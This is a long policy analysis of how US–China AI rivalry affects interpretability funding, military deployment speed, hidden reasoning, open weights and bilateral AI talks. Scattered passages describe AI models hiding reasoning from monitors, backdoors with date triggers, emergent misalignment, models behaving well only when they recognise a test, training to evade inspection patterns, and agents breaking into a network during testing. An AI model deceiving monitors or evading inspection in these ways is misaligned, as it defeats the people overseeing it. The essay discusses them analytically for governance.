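Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". According to the Transformer article, which is based on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote, he argues mainly that Chinese policy doesn't fit this idea. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for AI, never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The only commitment on general AI in the five-year plan published in March 2026 is to "explore development paths" for it.

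China also hasn't put its computing power under central control, as a state programme to build such a system would probably require. The Chinese company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

American warnings about China's progress have also been wrong. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicting in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. China's best language models were still behind in late 2026.

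The evidence on what China might do next is weaker. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, and the Chinese government could adopt that goal later even though its public plans leave it out. Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), that AI might at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent.

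Belief in a race can have effects even if there is no race. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the document made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. American rhetoric could therefore weaken standards in China and may also help create the race it describes.

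Other experts think the race is real and that the United States must win it. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing in 2026 that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". Amadori and colleagues describe a stronger version of this view, in which a small lead could grow so quickly once AI can do AI research that no rival would ever catch up. The leader could then disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. On that view, a rule that made the United States lose its lead would be a disaster however well the rule worked.

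Amadori and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the winner can control the superintelligence it builds. Interpretability research is partly meant to find out whether it can, so someone who wants to skip the research in order to win is relying on an answer nobody has yet.

### How much speed safety rules cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander accepts that the race matters but argues that current safety rules cost too little to decide it. Laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large companies to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. He estimates that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6.

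People who work at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1%. He adds another 1% for rules that campaigners may want next, such as outside audits. If the United States could previously train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, a drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander also considers a case where he has underestimated the cost of a rule by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Costs would then rise about 2.6 times, which on the same conversion would use up five to ten months, about as long as the whole current lead. His conclusion therefore depends on the rules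 staying cheap.

A rule that companies must understand a model before releasing it could delay them far more than the laws Alexander considers. Amodei proposes a wait of up to 90 days before a laboratory uses a new model to build the next one. That is roughly 15 to 30 times the delay implied by Alexander's figures, although a wait that applied only to public release would reduce the national lead less. Alexander's estimate is therefore a good reply to people who say that any safety rule would give China the lead, but a poor guide to how much delay a strict interpretability standard would cause.

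Safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect their models from theft, which could make the models harder for China to steal. Chip exports affect the lead much more than the rules Alexander considers. He cites an estimate that the chip sales to China under discussion when he wrote would reduce the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. Starting from a tenfold advantage, that reduction would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, using the same conversion.

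Alexander is suspicious of people who cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules but support selling it chips, and he names David Sacks as an example. Sacks's position is more consistent than it looks, because he defines winning as having the world run on American technology, which exports help achieve. But by that definition, a few days' delay for testing would hardly affect who wins.

The laws that most directly require explanations may also harm competitiveness the most. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applies to institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. A business that uses AI to choose between job applicants, for instance, must tell them about the system's inputs and methods and let those it rejects appeal. This would give suppliers a reason to make systems that customers can explain, but Alexander worries that the paperwork would discourage small businesses, schools and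 hospitals from using AI. He also thinks practical use of AI is the area where China is most likely to beat the United States.

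## What the two governments and their armed forces fund and require

Colorado's law makes businesses explain their AI systems for the benefit of the people those systems are used to judge. An army wants explanations because a weapon that fails without warning helps the enemy. The best argument that rivalry speeds interpretability is that a government expecting to face a capable opponent wants to use AI in war and administration, but can't safely rely on a system whose failures it can't predict. It therefore pays for research that would let it predict them.

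### Why an army would want to see inside

Suppose an AI system labels 100 satellite images for an intelligence analyst and gets 90 right. If she can't tell which ten are wrong, she has to check all 100 or accept ten mistakes. If a tool that reads the system's internal numbers marks 20 images as doubtful, including eight of the ten mistakes, she can check only those 20 and miss two mistakes. The interpretability cost in this example is negative because the tool makes the system more useful.

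Ordinary testing might identify the doubtful images too, but an enemy will look for conditions that the tests left out. A system that recognises tanks partly by the mud around them could pass every exercise and then miss a tank parked on tarmac. An engineer who had seen that it relied on mud could have predicted the failure.

The race models also give the argument some support, because in them rivalry weakens precautions least when a failure would mainly harm whoever causes it. That is true of a targeting system mistaking friendly vehicles for hostile ones, but not of an AI system escaping control or a misfire starting a war.

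The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Breaking Defense, says that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and calls this opacity a serious national security risk in itself. The group campaigns for AI safeguards, so it has an interest in presenting them as a security measure.

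A commander may not need to know how a system works to predict when it will fail. Thousands of trial runs or accurate uncertainty estimates from the system might be enough. Military demand for reliability could therefore lead to better tests and warnings without much progress in interpretability.

### DARPA's first programme

The US military funded research on explainable AI well before language models became popular. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They describe its goal as helping users of AI systems understand, trust and manage them.

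Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list questions a user might want to ask a system, including "When do you fail?", "When can I trust you?" and how to correct an error. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two military problems that researchers worked on: picking out events of interest from a mixture of media, as an intelligence analyst does, and choosing actions for an autonomous system in simulated missions.

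Teams in DARPA's explainable AI program had to test their explanations on people. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists three measures: whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance. Trust is the weakest measure, because a convincing explanation can lead someone to follow a system that is wrong. A tool that raised trust without changing performance might do more harm than good in a command post.

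One research group's user studies show how hard it was to help people understand AI agents. The group compared four ways of explaining an agent, which used saliency maps, the rewards the agent expected from its actions, or both. Some had strengths, but none was clearly best. The researchers suspected that users couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of its own, so they built one that did. The results were encouraging. But the researchers then realised that participants were spending much of their mental energy working out how to study the agent, on top of trying to understand it, and a soldier in combat would have even less attention to spare.

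Those results mostly concern explanations for users, so we can learn little from the programme about whether mechanistic interpretability would help an army. The results do suggest that a correct account of a model's internals could still be useless to the person who has to act on it.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme is weak evidence that rivalry with China drives funding for interpretability. Slides by its programme manager, David Gunning, list transport, medicine, finance and law alongside security and military uses, and DARPA planned the programme in 2015, two years before China published its national AI strategy. The Pentagon wanted explanations so that it could use machine learning, and that reason would have applied whoever its opponent was.

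### What followed the AI Action Plan

The 2025 Action Plan is easier to connect to rivalry because it refers to a race. Under the plan, DARPA was to lead a programme on interpretability, control (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). Its partners were to be the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models.

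In January 2026, the three agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities published in June, turned the workshop discussions into research challenges. NSF counts 15 challenges, five of which come under interpretability.

DARPA argues that the research needs public money because national security requires AI that can be certified for life-or-death use, and companies have left the work "underfunded and under-explored" because it has no immediate commercial payoff. If AI Forge funds thorough searches for rare faults, it will add research that competing laboratories have little reason to do themselves.

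Only the first of the five challenges is mainly about a model's internals. Its goal is to develop methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. The second is to find the causes of failures that emerge after many interactions, without access to the internals. The third is to automate explanations, though DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent but false accounts that people trust too much. The fourth is to explain why an AI agent took a whole sequence of actions. The fifth is to check the work of AI systems that do science, which mostly means evaluating their output.

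The sums are small. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, listed AI Forge at $40 million without saying what period that covers, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, told universities in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, not counting computing. At that limit, $40 million would pay for 26 projects. If the agencies split them evenly among the three research areas, about nine would be on interpretability.

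Progress has been slow by the standards of the field. DARPA asked universities what they could contribute and received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* page. By late August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The first round of applications had closed, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* gave no date for the next. Projects run for 12 months, so the first full results are unlikely before autumn 2027. Amodei forecast in 2025 that powerful AI might arrive by then.

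Other federal money for making AI understandable has less to do with China. Before the Action Plan, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that lets academic researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. NSF officials justified the grant by citing the need for scientific understanding, transparency and accountability. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, October 2026) reports a $7.5 million defence grant for SOLIR, a five-year university project to combine machine learning with explicit logical rules. One of the project's leaders hopes such systems will be able to explain how they reach their conclusions.

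For scale, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a much larger programme, which applies AI to scientific research.

| Programme | Sum | What it pays for | Reasons officials or researchers give |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | Access to the internals of language models | Scientific understanding, accountability |
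| AI Forge | $40 million | Interpretability, control, resistance to attack | Reliable military AI, "American AI dominance" |
| SOLIR | $7.5 million over five years | AI that combines learning with logical rules | Reliability, future defence |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | AI for science | Scientific discovery, US leadership in AI |

AI Forge receives less than a hundredth of what the Genesis Mission does. The comparison is rough, because the programmes may cover different periods and some Genesis money could support research on reliability. Both are justified as supporting American leadership in AI, but the much larger sum goes to using AI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027, so AI Forge is not part of a general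 expansion of research.

It is unclear how much of the $40 million the government would have spent without China. Military users would still have wanted reliable AI, as they did in 2015, and NSF was already paying for research on the internals of language models. Rivalry probably made the programme larger, or at least easier to justify. Its indirect effect may be greater, because an army that expected no serious opponent would be in less of a hurry to automate its decisions and so would have less need to understand the systems making them.

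### Speed as a requirement

On 9 January 2026, the same month as the AI Forge workshop, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy memo telling the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the memo, which was one of three coordinated memos issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for defence contractors.

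Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. If he uses the word as AI researchers do, he is telling commanders to accept systems that may not do what they want. But the sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and learning speed, so he may have meant imperfect agreement among the department's own offices. The practical instructions elsewhere in the memo are better evidence of what he wanted.

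Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" facing the department, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. The department must eliminate these where they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding, and officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, so it can set aside the department's own testing rules but not Congress's. Hegseth doesn't say which tests he considers excessive. Some may well have been, since a certificate that takes a year to obtain is of little use for software that changes every month.

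In the memo's most concrete rule, Hegseth orders the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. He also makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, so a supplier that wanted the military to study a new model for three months before using it would be at a disadvantage.

The thirty-day pace isn't necessarily reckless, because suppliers test models before releasing them and a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. Much of the planned use is office work. Hegseth wants to give leading models to three million civilian and military staff, and someone who uses one to shorten a report can check the result by reading it. Planning an attack calls for much more understanding of the model, but he sets the same pace for all levels of the forces. Another of his projects would develop AI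 agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

The deadline also conflicts with the research the department is funding. An AI Forge team has 12 months to develop and demonstrate a method. Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", so the armed forces should have replaced the model the team started with by the end of the project. The team's method will help only if it transfers quickly to new models, which is one reason DARPA wants automated tools.

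Hegseth also requires the chief digital and AI office to track how fast the department deploys AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions. These measures will largely determine which projects keep their funding. He does not ask for any measure of how well people understand a system. The word "interpretable" appears once in the memo, where it describes the results of a project on deterrence. Effects on missions could include failures, so a system that kept failing might lose its funding, but only after it had failed in use.

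Instead of long testing, he proposes constant trials in the field, with feedback from users within days. This should find common faults faster than a laboratory would, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that appear only under rare conditions, like the date-triggered vulnerabilities in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment.

The Pentagon had begun cutting its capacity for independent testing before the memo. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office doesn't specialise in AI, and he presented the cut as removing duplicated work, since the individual services also run tests. Still, the armed forces were about to receive new models every few months, with fewer people outside the services able to question the test results.

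Some of the same offices and officials work on both policies. The chief digital and AI office, which has to meet the 30-day deadline, is also one of AI Forge's government sponsors. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the Barrier Removal Board and also promotes the package of science programmes that includes AI Forge. According to NSF, the founders of AI Forge expect research on reliability to speed up adoption, which could reconcile the two policies. DARPA similarly thinks that tools that record where each part of an AI system came from would let the military deploy AI with "both speed and confidence".

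The two policies would support each other if such tools already existed, but Hegseth's 30-day rule applies now and the research has yet to produce any results. Hegseth let deployment speed up first, though he could have relaxed the deadlines for uses where nobody can yet explain a model's failures, or tied faster deployment to better tools.

### China's funding and rules

China's government also pays for this research. In 2022, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, opened a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. The plan aimed to make deep learning more robust, easier to explain and less heavily dependent on data. A Chinese hospital would want these improvements whether or not the United States was competing, so the plan is no better evidence than DARPA's first programme that rivalry leads governments to fund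 such research.

Counting each country's papers would not show which one understands its models better. A paper on saliency maps for medical scans and a paper on the internal mechanisms of a language model could both count as interpretability. A count would also miss tools that companies keep to themselves, and would require dividing the credit for papers that Chinese and American researchers write together.

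China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency centre published in September 2025, treats poor explainability as a risk that comes from the technology itself. It advises developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, but the framework is only guidance, and a developer can follow it without reaching any particular level of understanding of its system before release.

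The binding rules require less. Since 2021, China's personal information law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, much as Colorado's law would. China also requires developers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before release. In this respect it is stricter than the United States, but the assessment mainly tests what a model writes, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. A developer could pass without knowing anything about how the model works internally. The state's wish to control information explains this requirement better than competition with the United States does.

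Chinese military writers have expressed some of the same worries that appear in the Action Plan. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on military AI for a 2024 report. The writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war, and their concerns included opacity, poor data, weak communications networks and too little testing. Such articles show what defence experts discuss in public, but not what the People's Liberation Army requires before it uses a system, and a writer who describes an obstacle may be asking for more money to overcome it.

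If Chinese commanders take those doubts seriously, they have the same incentive as American ones to pay for explanations. They may also feel the same pressure to act before they have them. An officer in Beijing who reads Hegseth's memo learns that American forces intend to use each new model within a month and to treat testing as a possible obstacle. Waiting will then look more dangerous, even if the memo exaggerates how fast the Pentagon can move. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes the same change in American thinking, toward seeing delay in adopting military AI as a strategic risk.

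### Whether research and release standards have parted

Since 2025, the US government has created AI Forge, a programme for interpretability research, but its military leadership has reduced the time and independent staff available for checking systems before use. The research side is easy to overstate, because AI Forge had funded no projects by late August 2026, while Hegseth's instructions for the reductions took effect as soon as he signed them.

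Hegseth's memo gives no sign that the armed forces had ever required a supplier to explain a model's internal workings before deployment, so it would be wrong to say that the Pentagon abandoned an interpretability standard. The armed forces lost part of the testing process in which such a requirement might have developed, and some of the time in which testers could have applied new tools.

The evidence for China doesn't support a similar conclusion. Its government funds explainability research and controls the release of public chatbots, but those controls don't depend on understanding how the models work, and its military standards are largely secret. The Action Plan that led to AI Forge also made it harder to argue for guardrails, according to the Chinese participant who spoke to Samm Sacks. That participant was describing pressure on Chinese standards, but no one has documented a change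 in them.

Rivalry more clearly explains the push to deploy military AI quickly than the funding of interpretability research. In his memo, Hegseth calls military AI an arms race and gives the need to stay ahead of adversaries as his reason for moving faster. He never names China, and he says that commercial innovation is also driving the race, but his argument for accepting more risk would be much weaker without a capable adversary. The case for funding interpretability depends much less on rivalry, because an army, a hospital or a tax office needs to know when its systems will fail even if it has no rival.

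## How rivalry changes what outsiders can inspect and what rivals share

An army or hospital that buys an AI system usually has to rely on the maker's account of how it works, unless independent researchers can check. How much those researchers can inspect depends partly on where the model comes from. The leading American companies hide most of their models' reasoning, while many Chinese companies publish whole models for anyone to download. US–China rivalry has probably encouraged both practices.

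### Why American companies hide their models' reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. Google and Anthropic later adopted summaries too.

Withholding a model's reasoning steps is partly meant to make distillation harder. In distillation, a copier trains its own model on another model's outputs. If the copier asks for 17 × 24 and gets only "408", its model can memorise the answer. If the copier also gets the steps (17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408), its model can learn a method that works for other multiplications.

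DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it used R1 to teach smaller models. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and reward instead. The comparison doesn't separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the answers, but it shows why a competitor would want both.

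In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. A copier who is shown only a summary of the reasoning can therefore ask for a reconstruction. The reconstruction may have little to do with how Claude reached the answer, but invented steps can still teach a method if they lead to the right result.

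US officials and security agencies have made similar accusations. Beijing calls them groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

Anthropic estimates that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that cut applied to the 16 million exchanges, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples fall within that range, so the safeguards might leave a copier with plenty of material or far too little. This comparison is rough, since some exchanges are much more useful for training than others. The estimate also covers all of Anthropic's safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the reasoning.

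Chinese competition is only one reason for the secrecy. Four months before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning, and American competitors could also have learned from that text. But an American company can sue a domestic competitor for breaking its terms of use, while it has much less chance of stopping a foreign company that buys access through resellers and proxies. Chinese competition therefore gives it another reason to hide the text from every customer.

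OpenAI also gave a safety reason for hiding o1's chain of thought. It wanted to be able to monitor the model's reasoning, so it couldn't train that reasoning to be polite or acceptable. A company that shows the reasoning to customers will be tempted to do such training, which Korbak and colleagues warned could make the reasoning less revealing. Hidden reasoning may therefore tell the developer more than reasoning prepared for the public. Outsiders, however, have more trouble checking the developer's explanation of a model when the chain of thought is hidden from customers, even though the developer can explain the model as well as before.

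A 2025 Anthropic experiment illustrates what outsiders lose when they see only summaries of a model's reasoning. Researchers put hints in test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Any laboratory with enough computing power can repeat the test on R1. An outside laboratory testing a model that shows only summaries couldn't tell whether the model or the summary had left out the hint.

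The public knows about the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability because OpenAI measured it and published the result. Companies sometimes show a model's full reasoning text to testers they choose. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, access to GPT-5's reasoning. But this access depends on the company's consent, so a researcher who wants to investigate something the company would prefer to leave alone may not get it.

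Secrecy could also weaken a company's commercial reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable. If customers never see the full text, few will complain when it becomes terse or when the model starts reasoning in numbers instead of words. A company worried about distillation might even welcome the switch to numbers, since there would be no written steps to copy.

### What published weights make possible

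Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read its internal numbers, change them and see how the model behaves differently. The spider-and-ant experiment on Claude needed this kind of access, which only Anthropic had. Nanda could reproduce the core results outside Anthropic because Alibaba had published Qwen 3.6 27B.

Research on emergent misalignment shows the difference more fully. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some became malicious on unrelated subjects, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, which OpenAI sells a service for retraining. Outsiders could therefore produce the behaviour and measure how often it occurred, but they couldn't look inside the model for a cause.

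Betley and colleagues also found the effect, though less often, in an open-weight Qwen model for programming. Other researchers then produced it in smaller Qwen models and found that removing a single direction in the models' internal numbers eliminated most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI later did comparable work on GPT-4o itself, but outsiders who doubted its findings would have had to test them on a different model.

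Researchers now routinely study Chinese models, even at American companies that have their own. Anthropic's researchers used a Qwen model and one of Meta's Llama models to demonstrate a method for finding the internal patterns behind traits such as flattery. Researchers who study chains of thought often use DeepSeek's R1 or the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's output. These examples show that the practice is common, but not what share of interpretability research depends on it.

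Researchers also often study Google's Gemma models, and OpenAI published two open-weight models in 2025. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, research on small models would continue much as before. Research on large, recent models would suffer more, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones.

Rivalry explains some of this openness. A foreign business that would never send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The business also supplies the chips, which helps a developer that export controls have left short of them. Chinese companies also compete with one another for users, so they would probably publish some models even without an American rival. A company that has published models can still withhold later ones, as Alibaba did with the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

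Published weights still don't explain a model's behavior by themselves. Anyone who downloads them gets the same unlabelled numbers that the model's developers struggle to interpret, usually with less information about where they came from. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 but did not publish the training data, so a researcher who finds an odd behavior in the model can't search the data for its source. A hidden trigger like the one Hubinger and colleagues planted could also go unnoticed through years of public inspection if nobody thought to look for it.

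R1's size is another obstacle. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640. A university with one such server can't fit the full model on its chips, let alone the extra data that many interpretability methods record as a model runs. It will probably study a smaller related model and hope that the results apply to R1.

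Open weights also help interpretability research more than they help the release standard. Outsiders start inspecting the model when the developer publishes it, and by then anybody can use it. If they find a serious fault three months later, the developer can correct the next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs only on its own or its partners' servers.

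### Which interpretability work rivals could share

American and Chinese AI researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of the Americans' papers have no foreign author.

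Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways joint safety research could go wrong. It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help one country's AI catch up with the other's. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They apply these tests to four kinds of work and find that methods for verifying claims about AI systems and agreed protocols for developing them are easier to share than infrastructure or evaluations. Interpretability isn't one of the four, but the same tests can be applied to it.

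Publishing a method such as the Jacobian lens exposes few secrets and gives foreign researchers no access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic described how the lens works without releasing Claude's weights, and researchers can try it on models they already have. The remaining worry is that the method could help a rival build better models. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety techniques have done this, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers.

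That worry grows as interpretability becomes more useful. A laboratory that found a way to improve a model's reasoning by editing its internal numbers would have a competitive reason to keep the discovery secret. Rivals may therefore be least willing to share the tools that a race most encourages them to develop.

Running an interpretability tool on a secret model is harder. Suppose American officials wanted to know whether an unreleased Chinese model was likely to deceive its users. To run the tool themselves, they would need the model's weights, which no Chinese company would hand over. The company could instead run the tool and show the officials only a result agreed in advance, such as how often patterns linked to deception were active during a fixed set of tasks.

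The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as an analogy, works in a similar way. Member countries may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution the members have agreed on, so the observed country knows in advance how much a flight can reveal.

An AI version would have to limit what the inspector sees and also assure officials that the company had tested the model it meant to release, not a better-behaved copy. Research on verification could help, and Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the areas suitable for cooperation between rivals. They warn that a partner could build a flaw into a jointly developed tool so that its own systems always passed. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

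An inspection of this kind could give the officials a reason to worry, but for now even an honest result couldn't give them much assurance, because harmful computations can bypass the lens. A company that knew which patterns the inspectors would look for might also train its model, deliberately or not, until those patterns no longer appeared.

Joint testing before release raises a different problem, because each side may reveal useful knowledge to the other. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model to see how dangerous it could be, and the techniques they use can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of some models' standing instructions. A team testing for hacking skill would also have to reveal what it knows about hacking, while a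 test for false or biased answers would reveal much less.

Foreign testers might also need access to the model and the systems it runs on, and a hostile team could compromise both. The testers would need the model's full chain of thought to judge whether it behaved well only because it recognised the test. American companies hide that text partly to keep it from Chinese competitors, so they would be reluctant to show it to a Chinese team.

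Each country could instead test its own models by an agreed procedure and exchange the conclusions. That would avoid most of the risks, though each would have to trust results it couldn't reproduce. The procedure could require developers to repeat their tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither country would have to disclose weights, and both would be asking developers to understand more about their models before release.

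### What the two governments have discussed

Before the latest round of diplomacy, the United States and China had already held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The current dialogue grew out of trade talks. In New York in September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, The Business Times reported. Export controls were not on the agenda for that part of the talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the discussion, which China's commerce ministry called the first on AI under the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

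President Trump and President Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold their next round of talks in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

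The channel could increase the demand for interpretability, because a warning is more useful if the sender can explain what went wrong. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Chinese officials would want to know whether someone had ordered the attack and whether other copies of the model were likely to repeat it. The best evidence might be the agents' chains of thought, which the company normally keeps private. The US government would have to ask the company to disclose some of that text or ask the Chinese government to accept a summary.

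Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November round to deal with such details. Its article on Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three likely topics. The first is how to define and grade serious risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control. The second is which incidents to report, how quickly, and what information to share. The third is placing AI governance within wider exchanges that include more countries. None of these would require either country to reveal a model's parameters.

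Bessent came closer to the release standard in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If officials share only methods both countries already know, this exchange would be close to the work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe for rivals. Bessent did not mention interpretability in the quoted remarks, and comparing tests doesn't commit anyone to running them.

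Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

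VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who worries that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make. If an officer has a minute to approve a target and doesn't know why the system chose it, the officer is involved in the decision but has little basis for refusing.

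A few days later, Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement could set a minimum release standard in both countries, so meeting it would put neither at a disadvantage. The standard would help interpretability only if it required developers to look inside their models as well as test their outputs.

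Neither government seems close to accepting binding rules. VOA reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign ministry had already dismissed American calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Exchanging testing practices is a much smaller step that both governments could take without changing their minds about regulation.

It isn't clear whether they have taken it. The September discussion in New York took place, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place or published any results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

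## Evidence from nuclear weapons

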